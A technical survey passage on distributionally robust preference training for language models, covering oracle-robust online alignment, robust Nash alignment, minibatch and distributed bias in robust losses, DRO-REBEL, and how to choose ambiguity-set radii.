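In online training, the policy generates new responses and an oracle, such as a reward model or a pool of raters, labels them as training proceeds. Errors can then compound, because a policy that learns to exploit the oracle's bias generates more responses of the kind that the oracle overrates. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the adversary change the oracle's preference probability by up to ρ for every possible pair. The worst case has an exact form:

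robust loss = ordinary online loss + ρ × average of |m| over pairs that the policy generates.

For q = 0.8, a margin of 2 and ρ = 0.1, the loss rises from 0.53 to 0.73. The coefficient is ρ for every pair, whereas DPO-PRO's depends on how ambiguous the label is. This simple form holds only when the radius is smaller than the oracle's lowest probability for any response, so it does not cover near-certain labels.

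Each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw prompts, and generate two responses to each with the current policy.
2. Obtain labels from the oracle.
3. Estimate the gradients of the loss and the penalty, including the effect of the parameters on which responses the policy generates.
4. Take a step, and project the parameters back into a bounded set.

The penalty isn't convex, because changing the policy also changes the pairs over which it is averaged. The guarantee is therefore of stationarity, meaning the method approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat. On the order of 1/ε² labels are enough to bring the expected squared gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the objective, below ε. Bringing the gradient's length below ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels. The exact penalty holds for any policy with well-defined probabilities, but the rate requires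 a log-linear policy and a finite set of responses.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem with 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. The table shows the results for an oracle error of 0.075, averaged over ten runs. The third column is the average absolute log-ratio difference between two responses, which is the margin divided by β.

| Method | Loss under the true oracle | Average log-ratio difference | Worst-case loss |
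|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online training | 0.6923 | 0.493 | 0.6960 |
| Robust training | 0.6931 | 0.003 | 0.6932 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.039 | 0.6933 |

The robust policy's loss of 0.6931 equals log 2, the loss of the reference policy, so it has learned almost nothing. An extra KL penalty does about as well. The ordinarily trained policy learned little too, so the experiment confirms that the robust penalty lowers sensitivity to the oracle but doesn't show that a robust policy can also be useful. When Li and colleagues instead chose the radius so that the true reward fell by at most 0.001, they had to reduce the radius to 2.5 per cent of the actual oracle error.

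### Nash alignment

DPO assumes that each response has a hidden reward, which rules out cycles such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Nash learning from human feedback drops this assumption and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty about the preference probabilities, so the adversary chooses both the strongest opponent and the least favourable probabilities.

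For each prompt, the probabilities of all response pairs share one KL budget, ρ. Changing a 53 per cent preference to an even split uses 0.0018 of the budget, while doing the same to an 80 per cent preference uses 0.22. The adversary therefore reverses narrow preferences first, and the policy learns to rely less on them. But the shared budget makes the exact worst case hard to compute, because the best opponent depends on the probabilities and vice versa.

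The algorithm replaces the limit with a price γ on divergence and updates four quantities together:

1. Compute gradients for the policy, the opponent, the preference probabilities and γ.
2. Extrapolate each gradient as twice its current value minus its previous one, which reduces cycling.
3. Move the policy and γ to raise the objective, and the opponent and the probabilities to lower it.
4. Return the average policy over all steps.

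Ahmed and colleagues prove that after T steps the policy's worst-case value falls short of the best possible by at most ργ_min plus an amount of order 1/√T. Here γ_min is the smallest value allowed for the multiplier γ, and the theory requires it to be at least 1/(4 × the KL penalty strength). In their smallest experiment the penalty strength was 0.05, so at ρ = 0.2 the term ργ_min is at least 1, the full range of a win rate. A further assumption removes this term, but Ahmed and colleagues state that their experiments don't verify the guarantees.

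That experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. When the training and test radii matched, robust training closed 91 to 97 per cent of the gap between ordinary Nash training and the best robust value. Too large a radius hurt performance. Policies trained at ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than those from ordinary Nash training when the actual change was 0.1 or less.

For free-form text, the method uses sampled responses, a trained opponent model and a small network for the preference probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise posts. Three language models not used in training then compared its summaries with those from ordinary Nash training. The robust version won 49 to 71 per cent of comparisons at ρ = 0.01 and 62 to 73 per cent at ρ = 0.05. The baseline's opponent was a mixture of the policy and the reference, so some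 of the gain may come from the trained opponent rather than the uncertainty set.

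## Computing the robust update on minibatches, offline and online

The worst-case weights depend on the losses of the whole dataset, but each training step uses only a minibatch, perhaps 128 pairs out of 60,000. Computing the weights from the minibatch alone optimises a milder objective than the intended one. How much milder depends on the batch size and on how the code divides the pairs among processors. Online training complicates this further because the policy generates its own training data, so the ball moves from one round to the next.

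### Why a small batch underestimates the robust loss

The KL objective at τ = 1 is the logarithm of the average of exp(loss). Suppose the four pairs arrive in two batches, pairs 1 and 2 first and then pairs 3 and 4. The average of exp(loss) is 1.44 in the first batch and 6.74 in the second, and the logarithms of these averages are 0.36 and 1.91. The mean of the two logarithms is 1.13, but the objective on all four pairs together is 1.41. The logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average.

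The table averages over every way of drawing a batch from the four pairs.

| Pairs per batch | Average objective | Average weights of pairs 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.143, 0.184, 0.242, 0.431 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.100, 0.134, 0.198, 0.568 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.075, 0.101, 0.150, 0.674 |

With one pair per batch, robust training is the same as plain DPO. Batches of two pairs at τ = 1 give roughly the same weights as the full set at τ = 2.

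Other balls have the same bias. With all the dual variables fixed, each dual form is a plain average over examples, which a minibatch estimates without bias. But when the dual variables are optimised separately on each batch, the average of the batch minima cannot exceed the minimum for the whole dataset. The square root in WDPO's gradient penalty also makes minibatch estimates too low on average. At unit margin sensitivity, the root mean square gradient is 0.585 over all four pairs, but computing it separately on the two halves gives an average of 0.537.

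The batch size also limits how much weight any pair can receive. In a dataset of N pairs, each pair appears in a fraction B/N of the batches of size B, and its weight within a batch is at most 1. Its average weight is therefore at most B/N, which is the cap that CVaR imposes at fraction 1/B. With batches of 128, the training objective can be no harsher than the mean loss on the worst 0.8 per cent of the data, whatever the radius of the reweighting ball. This cap can reduce the influence of wrong labels. For a total variation ball of radius 0.1 and a dataset of 60,000 pairs, batches of 128 lower the maximum weight of one mislabelled pair from 10 per cent to 0.023 per cent.

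### How large the batch has to be

For the KL objective, a Taylor expansion gives the approximate bias as

τ × D / (2B),

where D is the chi-squared divergence of the full dataset's exponential weights. If the four losses are equally common in a large dataset, D is 0.97 at τ = 1, and the bias is about 0.06 for batches of 8 and 0.004 for batches of 128. The approximation fails unless B is much larger than D. Suppose the weights concentrate on the equivalent of 600 pairs out of 60,000. Then D is 99, and a batch of 128 contains only one or two of the pairs that matter.

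For other sets, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the bias when losses lie between 0 and L. Up to constant factors, the bounds are

- L/√(αB) for CVaR at fraction α
- L√((1 + ρ) log B / B) for a chi-squared ball of radius ρ
- a term that shrinks as 1/B for a fixed penalty on chi-squared divergence.

The chi-squared divergence here includes the factor of ½. With batches of 128, the CVaR expression is 0.125L for the worst half of the data and 0.88L for the worst 1 per cent, so it is almost uninformative for very small fractions. These bounds compare losses at fixed parameters, so they also apply to neural networks if the losses are bounded. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) proves that, for smooth functions of an average, the bias of the minibatch gradient falls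 as a power of the batch size.

A minibatch gradient is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average batch-level objective. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues show that minimising this objective nearly minimises the full robust loss if the batch is large enough. In their experiments with linear classifiers on digits and ImageNet, the error was negligible even for batches of 10.

That finding may not carry over to the most aggressive settings for preference data. KLDPO's leaderboard runs at τ = 0.005 trained mainly on the hardest few pairs in each random batch of 128, so a different batch size would have changed the objective.

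### Correcting the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo starts from a small batch and occasionally adds a correction from a larger one. Levy and colleagues adapt an estimator by Blanchet and Glynn, in which each step does the following:

1. Draw a small batch and compute its robust gradient.
2. Choose a level j at random, with each level half as likely as the one below it.
3. Draw a batch 2^j times as large. Subtract the average of the robust gradients of its two halves from the robust gradient of the whole.
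4. Divide the difference by the probability of level j and add it to the first gradient.

The same arithmetic works for the objective. For the split of the four pairs above, the correction is 1.41 − 1.13, which comes to 0.27 using the unrounded values. If the algorithm makes this correction half the time, it doubles the correction to 0.55. Over all possible draws, the objective on batches of two averages 1.21 and the correction averages 0.20, which adds up to the full value of 1.41.

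Going from batches of 8 to 1,024 takes seven doublings. Large batches are rare, so a step uses about 60 pairs on average, yet the gradient has no more bias than one computed from 1,024 pairs.

The disadvantage is that the gradient estimates are noisy. In the example, the doubled correction adds coefficients of −0.28 and −0.37 to pairs 1 and 2. If the small batch in that step consisted of pairs 3 and 4, gradient descent would raise the losses of the two easy pairs. Levy and colleagues found that ordinary minibatches with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate worked better in practice. For a chi-squared ball, the variance can also be too large for their proof, so they apply the method to the penalised problem and search over the penalty weight on divergence.

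### Carrying information between batches

A cheaper remedy is to keep a number that summarises the losses outside the current batch. The KL objective at a fixed temperature equals

min over u of { u − τ + τ × mean of exp((ℓᵢ − u)/τ) },

and the minimum is at u = τ log M(τ), where M(τ) is the average of exp(ℓ/τ). If the algorithm treats u as one more parameter, each minibatch gives an unbiased gradient for both u and the policy. Each step does the following:

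1. Compute eᵢ = exp((ℓᵢ − u)/τ) for each pair in the batch.
2. Take a policy step on the average of eᵢ ℓᵢ, holding eᵢ constant.
3. Raise u if the average of eᵢ exceeds 1, and lower it otherwise.

At u = 1.41, the factors for pairs 1 and 2 average 0.35 and those for pairs 3 and 4 average 1.65. The harder batch therefore produces a larger step, and over both batches the pairs get their correct weights. Gradient clipping can undo this weighting by shrinking the large steps. The method is also fragile at low temperatures, because at τ = 0.1 underestimating u by 0.5 multiplies every gradient by 148.

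For CVaR, u tracks a quantile of the losses. With α = 0.5 and u = 0.7, a batch of pairs 1 and 2 contributes nothing, while both pairs count in full in a batch of pairs 3 and 4. Training on only the harder half of each batch would instead use pairs 2 and 4.

A chi-squared ball needs a second variable, the multiplier λ, which appears in a denominator and makes the gradients unstable. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that this version fails to converge in practice. For a small radius, one alternative is to maintain running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the losses and use them in the closed form for the weights.

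Compositional optimisation treats the KL objective as a function of an average and tracks that average directly. A simple version updates

v ← (1 − γ)v + γ × batch mean of exp(ℓᵢ/τ)

and gives pair i the weight exp(ℓᵢ/τ)/(Bv). Suppose v starts at its correct value of 4.09, γ is 0.1, and the two halves of the batch arrive in order. Averaged over the two steps, the weights are 0.080, 0.108, 0.149 and 0.670, close to those for the full batch. Changes in the policy make v out of date, so a smaller γ reduces noise but makes the estimate slower to adapt.

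### Guarantees for convex and non-convex losses

For convex losses, Levy and colleagues compare how many gradient evaluations each method needs to come within ε of the lowest robust loss. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and N is the dataset size.

| Method | CVaR at fraction α | Chi-squared ball, radius ρ | Chi-squared penalty, strength λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset at every step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
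| Joint descent on the dual variable | 1/(α²ε²) | no bound given | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Lower limit for any method | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

Ordinary stochastic training needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, and robust training with CVaR needs about 1/α times as many, where α is the fraction of the data that the developer wants to protect.

Most results for non-convex losses guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. Jikai Jin and colleagues' 2021 method uses normalised minibatch gradients with momentum. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) reports that this method brings the gradient's length below ε in about 1/ε⁴ evaluations. That result covers fixed penalties on KL and chi-squared divergence.

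*An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives RECOVER, a compositional method for the KL penalty whose sample complexity is optimal under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss, so every stationary point is a global minimum. No one has shown that it holds for preference training of a full language model. The paper left the case of a KL ball of fixed radius as an open problem, which *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* later addressed with a compositional method that doesn't store a weight for each example.

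Sinkhorn sets average over many altered versions of each example, so the bias depends on the number of altered copies per example. With a single copy, the log-mean-exp is just that copy's loss, and the method becomes ordinary training on noisy inputs. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) therefore runs an inner loop that fits a dual variable for a sampled example before each model update. It needs on the order of 1/δ⁴ gradient evaluations to bring the gradient's length below δ. The batch for the model's gradient can stay at a constant size, but the theorem also requires a second batch that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

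### Two pairs per device

In language-model training, the batch used to compute each pair's weight may be much smaller than the batch size in the configuration file. For example, a batch of 16 pairs split evenly across eight devices leaves two pairs on each. If each device normalises its own weights, it contributes one eighth of the total weight, however easy or hard its pairs are.

Suppose that one device holds pairs 1 and 2 and another holds pairs 3 and 4.

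| Ball or objective | Correct weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Weights when each device normalises its own |
|---|---|---|
| KL, τ = 1 | 0.075, 0.101, 0.150, 0.674 | 0.213, 0.287, 0.091, 0.409 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.5 | 0.083, 0.145, 0.229, 0.543 | 0.073, 0.427, 0.073, 0.427 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

In every row, pair 2 gets more weight than pair 3 despite its lower loss, because pair 3 shares a device with pair 4. The chi-squared weights also do not reflect the size of the losses. With two pairs and a radius below 1, the pair with the higher loss gets (1 + √ρ)/2 of the weight whether the difference is 0.01 or 10. With one pair per device, the code runs plain DPO without raising an error.

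The all-gather that Xu and colleagues use to reduce this noise adds almost no communication. In 32-bit precision, 128 losses take up 512 bytes, whereas the 16-bit gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes. Sahu and Wells gather the losses in the same way for their chi-squared method. Every device then runs the same threshold search on the same losses, so the devices don't have to exchange the result.

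### Gradient accumulation

When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the code splits it into micro-batches, processes them in successive accumulation steps, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. An all-gather does not combine losses from different accumulation steps. In their emotion experiment, Xu and colleagues used a batch of 64 on one GPU with two accumulation steps, or 32 pairs at a time. Unless their code keeps losses from one step to the next, each set of weights covers 32 pairs instead of 64.

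For KL at a fixed temperature, an exact solution needs no extra forward pass. The normalising sum is a single number that divides every weight, so the code can apply it after the last micro-batch:

```python
total = torch.zeros((), device=device)
for micro in microbatches:
    losses = dpo_losses(micro).float()
    e = torch.exp((losses.detach() - c) / tau)  # same c on every worker
    (e * losses).sum().backward()               # gradients accumulate
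    total += e.sum()
torch.distributed.all_reduce(total)             # sum over all workers
for p in policy.parameters():
    if p.grad is not None:
        p.grad *= num_workers / total
```

The factor `num_workers` is correct only if the framework averages gradients over workers. If the framework also divides each loss by the number of accumulation steps, the last line must multiply by that number too. Clipping must come after this rescaling. The constant c cancels from the result and only prevents overflow. The largest loss from the previous step is a reasonable choice for c, but at very low temperatures a higher loss in the new batch can still cause overflow.

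With a fixed-radius ball, total variation or CVaR, no pair's weight can be computed until all the losses are known. The usual solution is to compute all the losses without gradients, then repeat the forward pass and backpropagate with the weights fixed. Randomness such as dropout must be off or identical in both forward passes, or the weights will be based on slightly different losses from the ones they multiply. An approximation that takes less compute is to estimate the threshold or temperature from a stored list of recent losses.

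One way to test distributed code is to run the four losses through two workers and compare the combined coefficients with the table. A second test with one worker and two accumulation steps should give the same coefficients.

### REBEL and the DRO-REBEL loop

The methods so far train on a fixed dataset. REBEL, which Zhaolin Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on responses that the current policy generates. In round t, it looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the current policy π_t, with a KL penalty of strength 1/η. This is the problem from which DPO is derived, with π_t as the reference policy and 1/η in place of β. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the best policy therefore satisfies

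(1/η) [ log(π(y₁ | x)/π_t(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_t(y₂ | x)) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

DPO uses the corresponding relation to predict which response a rater will prefer. REBEL has numerical rewards, so it fits the equation by least squares. Its loss for a pair is the squared difference between the two sides.

DRO-REBEL, the method of Sahu and Wells, makes each round's regression robust:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate two responses to each with π_t.
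2. Score the responses with the reward function and record the reward differences.
3. Keep a frozen copy of π_t as the reference.
4. For K inner steps, compute the squared losses on the batch and take a gradient step on their robust version.
5. Make the result π_{t+1}, discard the batch and return to step 1.

Step 4 uses exponential weights for KL, a threshold search for chi-squared and a gradient penalty for Wasserstein. The earlier corrections to the KL gradient and the chi-squared dual still apply. The reference policy changes every round, so the penalty for moving away from it limits each update but doesn't keep the final policy close to the original model.

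The squared loss changes which pairs get the most weight. At the first inner step, the policy equals π_t, so the left side of the equation is zero and each loss is the squared reward difference. Reward differences of 0.45, 0.71, 0.95 and 1.55 give the familiar losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.4. KL weighting at τ = 1 then gives pair 4 a weight of 0.674 and raises its share of the gradient pull from 42 to 81 per cent. Pair 4 gets this weight because its two responses differ most in reward, although the policy hasn't yet learned from any of the pairs.

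This is a risk if the reward model has flaws. A response that scores far too high because of a flaw creates a large reward difference, so the robust update teaches the policy that response first. Random errors in the rewards also raise the expected squared loss and therefore the weight. Sahu and Wells's theory allows for such errors but assumes they average to zero, which excludes a consistent flaw.

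### What the online experiments compare

In their emotion experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 for 40 rounds with 64 fresh pairs per round and η = 0.01. The rewards came from predicted probabilities, so they lay between 0 and 1. Solving each regression exactly could therefore change the log-ratio difference between two responses by at most 0.01 per round, or 0.4 in total, which would multiply their relative odds by about 1.5. Any larger change would have to come from inexact fitting, such as inner steps that overshoot.

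Their DPO baselines also received fresh pairs in each round, but with only a preference label sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. With a reward difference of 0.2, that label favours the better response 55 per cent of the time, rising to only 73 per cent at the largest possible difference. REBEL used the reward difference itself. Sahu and Wells found that the robust REBEL methods held up better than the DPO methods as the reward mixture changed, but some of that advantage may come from the more detailed feedback.

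In another experiment, they trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts and tested them on Anthropic HH. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the policy favoured the preferred response more than its reference did. The reported uncertainties range from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
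| KL-REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

KL weighting adds 2.0 and 2.5 points to DPO, and 2.6 and 2.3 to REBEL, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on the choice of loss. The error in the chi-squared dual makes the last row hard to attribute to a ball of any particular radius. Sahu and Wells also generated ten responses to each prompt and kept the ones with the highest and lowest scores, instead of drawing two independent samples as in the loop above, so the ball surrounded a distribution with unusually large reward differences.

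### When the centre of the ball moves

In offline training, the ball stays centred on one dataset. In DRO-REBEL, the nominal distribution in round t consists of prompts, pairs of responses from π_t and their reward differences. The radius therefore measures distance from the data generated with the current policy, and the distribution for the same future users can be inside the ball in one round and outside it in the next.

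Suppose 10 per cent of the pairs contain a step-by-step answer, and the developer wants protection in case such pairs make up 30 per cent of the relevant cases after deployment. If only their share changes, the chi-squared divergence is 0.44. If training then makes these answers rarer, so that they appear in 1 per cent of pairs, the divergence to the same target rises to 8.5. A batch of 64 also has a 53 per cent chance of containing no such pair, and reweighting that batch cannot protect users in those cases.

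When the policy begins to favour responses that the original data didn't cover, online training collects rewards for them in the next round, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset. The ball then has to cover only the remaining shifts, such as a different mix of prompts. As in offline training, KL and chi-squared weights cannot represent users who would judge the same response differently.

The theory also treats each round separately. Sahu and Wells bound the distance between the parameters fitted to a round's batch and the ideal robust solution for that round, but they do not show that the final policy performs well on every distribution near the original data. Their bounds also require the response pairs to stay varied in every round and under every distribution in the ball. This requirement is harder to meet as the policy becomes more certain. A policy that gives two responses equal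 probability produces both in half of its pairs, but one that gives the first a probability of 0.99 does so in only 2 per cent.

Taking the second response in each pair from a fixed source can keep rare responses in the data. The definition of DRO-REBEL allows this, although Sahu and Wells study the version in which both responses come from the current policy. If 10 per cent of the fixed source's responses are step-by-step answers, at least 10 per cent of the pairs will contain one on average, however rarely the policy produces them.

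## Setting the size of the ambiguity set

Every robust method requires the developer to choose a radius or a temperature. If the resulting ambiguity set is too small, it leaves out the distribution shift that matters, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. The published theorems are little help because they take the radius as given.

### What a radius allows

One way to interpret a radius is to ask how much a group's share of the data could grow. If the share changes from p to s and nothing else changes, the divergences are

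- KL: s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p))
- chi-squared: (s − p)² / (p(1 − p))
- total variation: |s − p|.

| Change in the group's share | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.144 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

No fixed factor converts one column into another. From the first row to the second, KL barely changes, chi-squared nearly halves and total variation more than doubles. The rule that chi-squared is twice KL at small radii works well in the last row but badly in the first.

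A ball that contains the expected shift also contains every other shift of the same size. With a KL radius of 0.154, the adversary can raise a group's share of the data from 10 to 30 per cent. If 5 per cent of the pairs are mislabelled, it can instead raise their share to 21 per cent.

Even two chi-squared radii may not be comparable. The radius that Kim and colleagues use in DPO-PRO applies to each pair's label probability separately, so a radius of 0.1 lets an 80 per cent preference fall to 67 per cent. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 over the whole population allows the same fall for every pair at once, but it also lets the adversary change only 4.4 per cent of the pairs and cut their probabilities from 80 to 20 per cent.

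### What to log during training

A temperature doesn't correspond to any fixed shift, so a fixed-temperature run needs a record of how uneven its weights become.

```python
def weight_report(w):                    # full-batch weights, summing to 1
    n = w.numel()
    return {
        "kl": torch.xlogy(w, n * w).sum(),
        "largest": n * w.max(),          # 1 means equal weights
        "ess": 1 / (w**2).sum(),
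    }
```

For the batch of four pairs at τ = 1, this returns 0.41, 2.7 and 2.0. The last value is the effective sample size (listed earlier as effective pairs), so the weighted gradient is roughly as noisy as a plain average over two pairs.

The effective sample size equals n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the weights, so a chi-squared ball of radius ρ guarantees at least n/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5, this minimum is two thirds of the data, or 40,000 of 60,000 pairs. The KL ball of radius 0.25 matches this ball for small shifts, but it lets a single pair take 3.7 per cent of the weight, which can reduce the effective sample size to about 700.

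Batch measurements can miss this concentration, since the KL divergence of 128 weights can't exceed log 128, or 4.85. It is worth computing the losses and resulting weights for a fixed sample of several thousand pairs every few hundred steps. Adding up these weights by data source and annotator shows which ones the reweighting emphasises. If one annotator's pairs receive most of the weight, someone should read them before training continues.

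### When the ball is too large

The reference policy has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every pair, whichever response the rater preferred, so its robust loss is also 0.693 in any ball of reweighted or relabelled pairs. If a trained policy has a higher robust loss on held-out data, its worst-case guarantee is weaker than that of the model before preference training.

Suppose the held-out losses have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chi-squared robust loss is then at most 0.55 + 0.3√ρ, which stays below 0.693 up to a radius ρ of 0.23. This radius allows a group to grow from 20 to 39 per cent of the data. For larger shifts, the bound no longer shows that the policy is better than the reference.

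If the radius is large enough, ideal robust training returns the reference policy. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer the same response in every pair. If the adversary can change this to an even split, every policy has an average loss of at least log 2 under that distribution, and the reference policy achieves exactly log 2. The adversary can make this change when the radius is at least 0.22 in KL, 0.56 in chi-squared or 0.30 in total variation. With one label per pair, a large model may still reach a low training loss by memorising the labels, so the problem may not show in the training curve.

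A fixed temperature never removes the preference entirely, but a low one can nearly do so. In the same example, KLDPO settles at a margin of log 4 × τ/(1 + τ), which falls from 0.69 at τ = 1 to 0.13 at τ = 0.1 and 0.007 at τ = 0.005.

### How quickly the fitted policy approaches the robust optimum

The robust optimum is the set of parameters with the lowest robust loss over the whole population, for a given ball. For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues bound the distance between this optimum and the parameters fitted to n pairs. Their bound for WDPO, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

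squared distance ≤ √( 8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²κ²n) ).

Here K is the largest possible loss and γ measures the curvature of the logistic loss. The coverage constant κ is the average squared difference between the two responses' features, in the direction where this average is smallest. The distance shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO.

The proof has three steps:

1. The robust loss on the sample is within about n^(−1/2) of the population's robust loss.
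2. The fitted parameters have the lowest sample loss, so their population loss exceeds the optimum by at most twice that gap.
3. The robust loss rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from the optimum, so the squared distance is also of order n^(−1/2).

Plain DPO allows a more direct argument. The gradient of the sample loss at the true parameters is an average of n terms with mean zero, so it is of order n^(−1/2). Because of the loss's curvature, the distance between the estimated and true parameters is of the same order. Xu and colleagues could not use this argument because the gradient of a worst-case loss is not the worst case of the gradients. They left open whether a faster rate is possible. Their slower rate is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that robust training needs more data.

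The KLDPO bound has the same rate, but with the exponential factor described earlier. The printed version has exp(L/λ_min) under the square root, but this should be exp(2L/λ_min) because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the square of the range.

Even the WDPO bound is too loose for planning a dataset. In an example with ten features, β = 0.1, parameter vectors of length at most 1 and the best possible coverage, the bound on the distance is 4.6 with 60,000 pairs and 95 per cent confidence. Any two allowed parameter vectors are at most 2 apart, so the bound is informative only when it falls below 2. That takes more than 1.7 million pairs, or about 9 billion at β = 0.01.

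### The dispute over the proof

Sahu and Wells found a gap in the first step, which holds only for parameters chosen in advance. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and the sample gives an estimate of each one's loss, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.01. The lowest estimate, which belongs to the fitted policy, will typically be about 0.03 too low, even though most of the estimates are accurate. The same problem affects the dual variable, which the algorithm also fits to the data.

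The repair covers the space of parameters and dual variables with a fine grid, applies the bound at every grid point, and uses the smoothness of the loss to extend the bound to the points in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters d, which increases the bound on the squared distance by a factor of about √d.

Sahu and Wells also point out that the original bounds depend on dimension, although they appear not to. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the coverage constant κ is at most 4/d, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, κ is at most 0.004, and the WDPO bound requires 10,000 times as much data as it does with ten.

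Sahu and Wells prove a faster rate for Wasserstein and KL balls, with a squared distance of order d/n, which matches ordinary training up to logarithmic factors. For the Wasserstein ball, they study the gradient at the robust optimum, where only the dual variable varies, so their bound has to hold uniformly over one number instead of the whole parameter space.

The theorems cover REBEL's squared loss on reward differences. The paper's introduction also claims the rate for WDPO and KLDPO, but its discussion and conclusion call the extension to DPO losses a conjecture, so the faster rates mentioned earlier for those two methods should count as unproven. The KL proof assumes random noise in the observed rewards, which keeps the losses from all being equal, whereas every DPO loss equals log 2 at the reference policy.

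For chi-squared balls, Sahu and Wells prove only the slower rate and conjecture the faster one. Their conclusion that robustness carries no statistical penalty refers only to the rate, since the constant in the KL bound still grows exponentially as λ_min falls.

### What the assumptions leave out

In a log-linear policy, the margin is linear in the parameters, so the DPO loss is convex. In a neural network, the margin is generally nonlinear in the parameters, which can make the loss non-convex. Xu and colleagues state that their analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but smoothness alone does not guarantee the strong convexity that the third step requires. Different parameter values can also produce the same outputs, so a large distance between parameters need not mean different behaviour. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 60,000 pairs, d/n is about 130,000.

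The coverage condition must hold for every distribution in the ball. Suppose only 10 per cent of the pairs contain one response that cites a source and one that doesn't. An adversary that removes those pairs leaves no information about how people value citations. This requires a KL radius of only 0.105 or a chi-squared radius of 0.11, so the theorems don't apply at or above those radii.

The bounds describe how well a sample identifies the robust optimum for a chosen ball, but they don't predict performance after a particular shift. A developer could find the exact optimum for a radius of 0.1 and still serve users whose preferences lie far outside that ball. If the future distribution lies inside the ball, the average DPO loss can't exceed the robust loss, but a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee good responses.

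### Choosing a radius in practice

The radius depends on what the ball is meant to cover. A chi-squared radius of about 2.7/n, or 0.000045 for 60,000 pairs, is enough to cover sampling error in the average loss with 95 per cent confidence. Covering a shift in which a group's share grows from 20 to 40 per cent requires a radius of 0.25, more than 5,000 times as large. Theorems in which the radius shrinks with n, such as the one behind WDPO, therefore address a much smaller problem than preference shift.

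A developer who can describe a plausible shift can calculate a radius from the formulas above. A company that expects a group to grow from 20 to at most 40 per cent of its users could start with a KL radius of 0.105. This radius is a minimum, because the new users may also differ from the existing members of the group.

If the data contain several groups or annotator pools, the developer can use them to imitate a shift:

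1. Leave out one group and train on the others at each candidate radius, including zero.
2. Measure performance on the group left out.
3. Repeat this for every group.
4. Pick the radius with the best average result, then retrain on all the groups.

Leaving out each of five groups in turn and testing four radii takes 20 training runs before the final one, so the search may have to use a smaller model. The chosen radius is the one that worked best on the groups left out. It doesn't measure the distance between groups, because reweighting the training pairs can't reproduce a group that is missing from them. If the differences between radii are within the noise, the smaller radius is the safer choice.

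For DPO-PRO, a natural starting point is ρ = 1/k, where k is the number of independent raters who judge each pair. The standard error of their average vote is √(q(1 − q)/k), and DPO-PRO can move the label probability by √(ρq(1 − q)), so this choice allows a shift of one standard error. In the maternal health experiment, Kim and colleagues queried a language-model judge ten times per pair and used ρ = 0.1, which fits this rule.

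A sweep over temperatures should account for the spread of the losses. A developer can estimate their standard deviation, s, from a short run of plain DPO and use it in the earlier approximation for the temperature, s/√(2ρ). At a KL radius ρ of 0.1, the approximation gives a temperature of about 0.67 if s is 0.3 and 0.067 if s is 0.03. The developer can then choose the largest radius that keeps performance on ordinary held-out data within a tolerance set in advance.

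### Published settings

The table translates published settings into the changes they allow in a group's share of the weight or in the probability of a label.

| Method | Setting | Change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | τ from 0.005 to 5 | depends on the losses |
| WDPO, Xu and colleagues | penalty strength 0.005 and 0.01 | depends on the gradients |
| Segment weighting, Jin and colleagues | KL radius 0.01 | group share from 20% to 26% |
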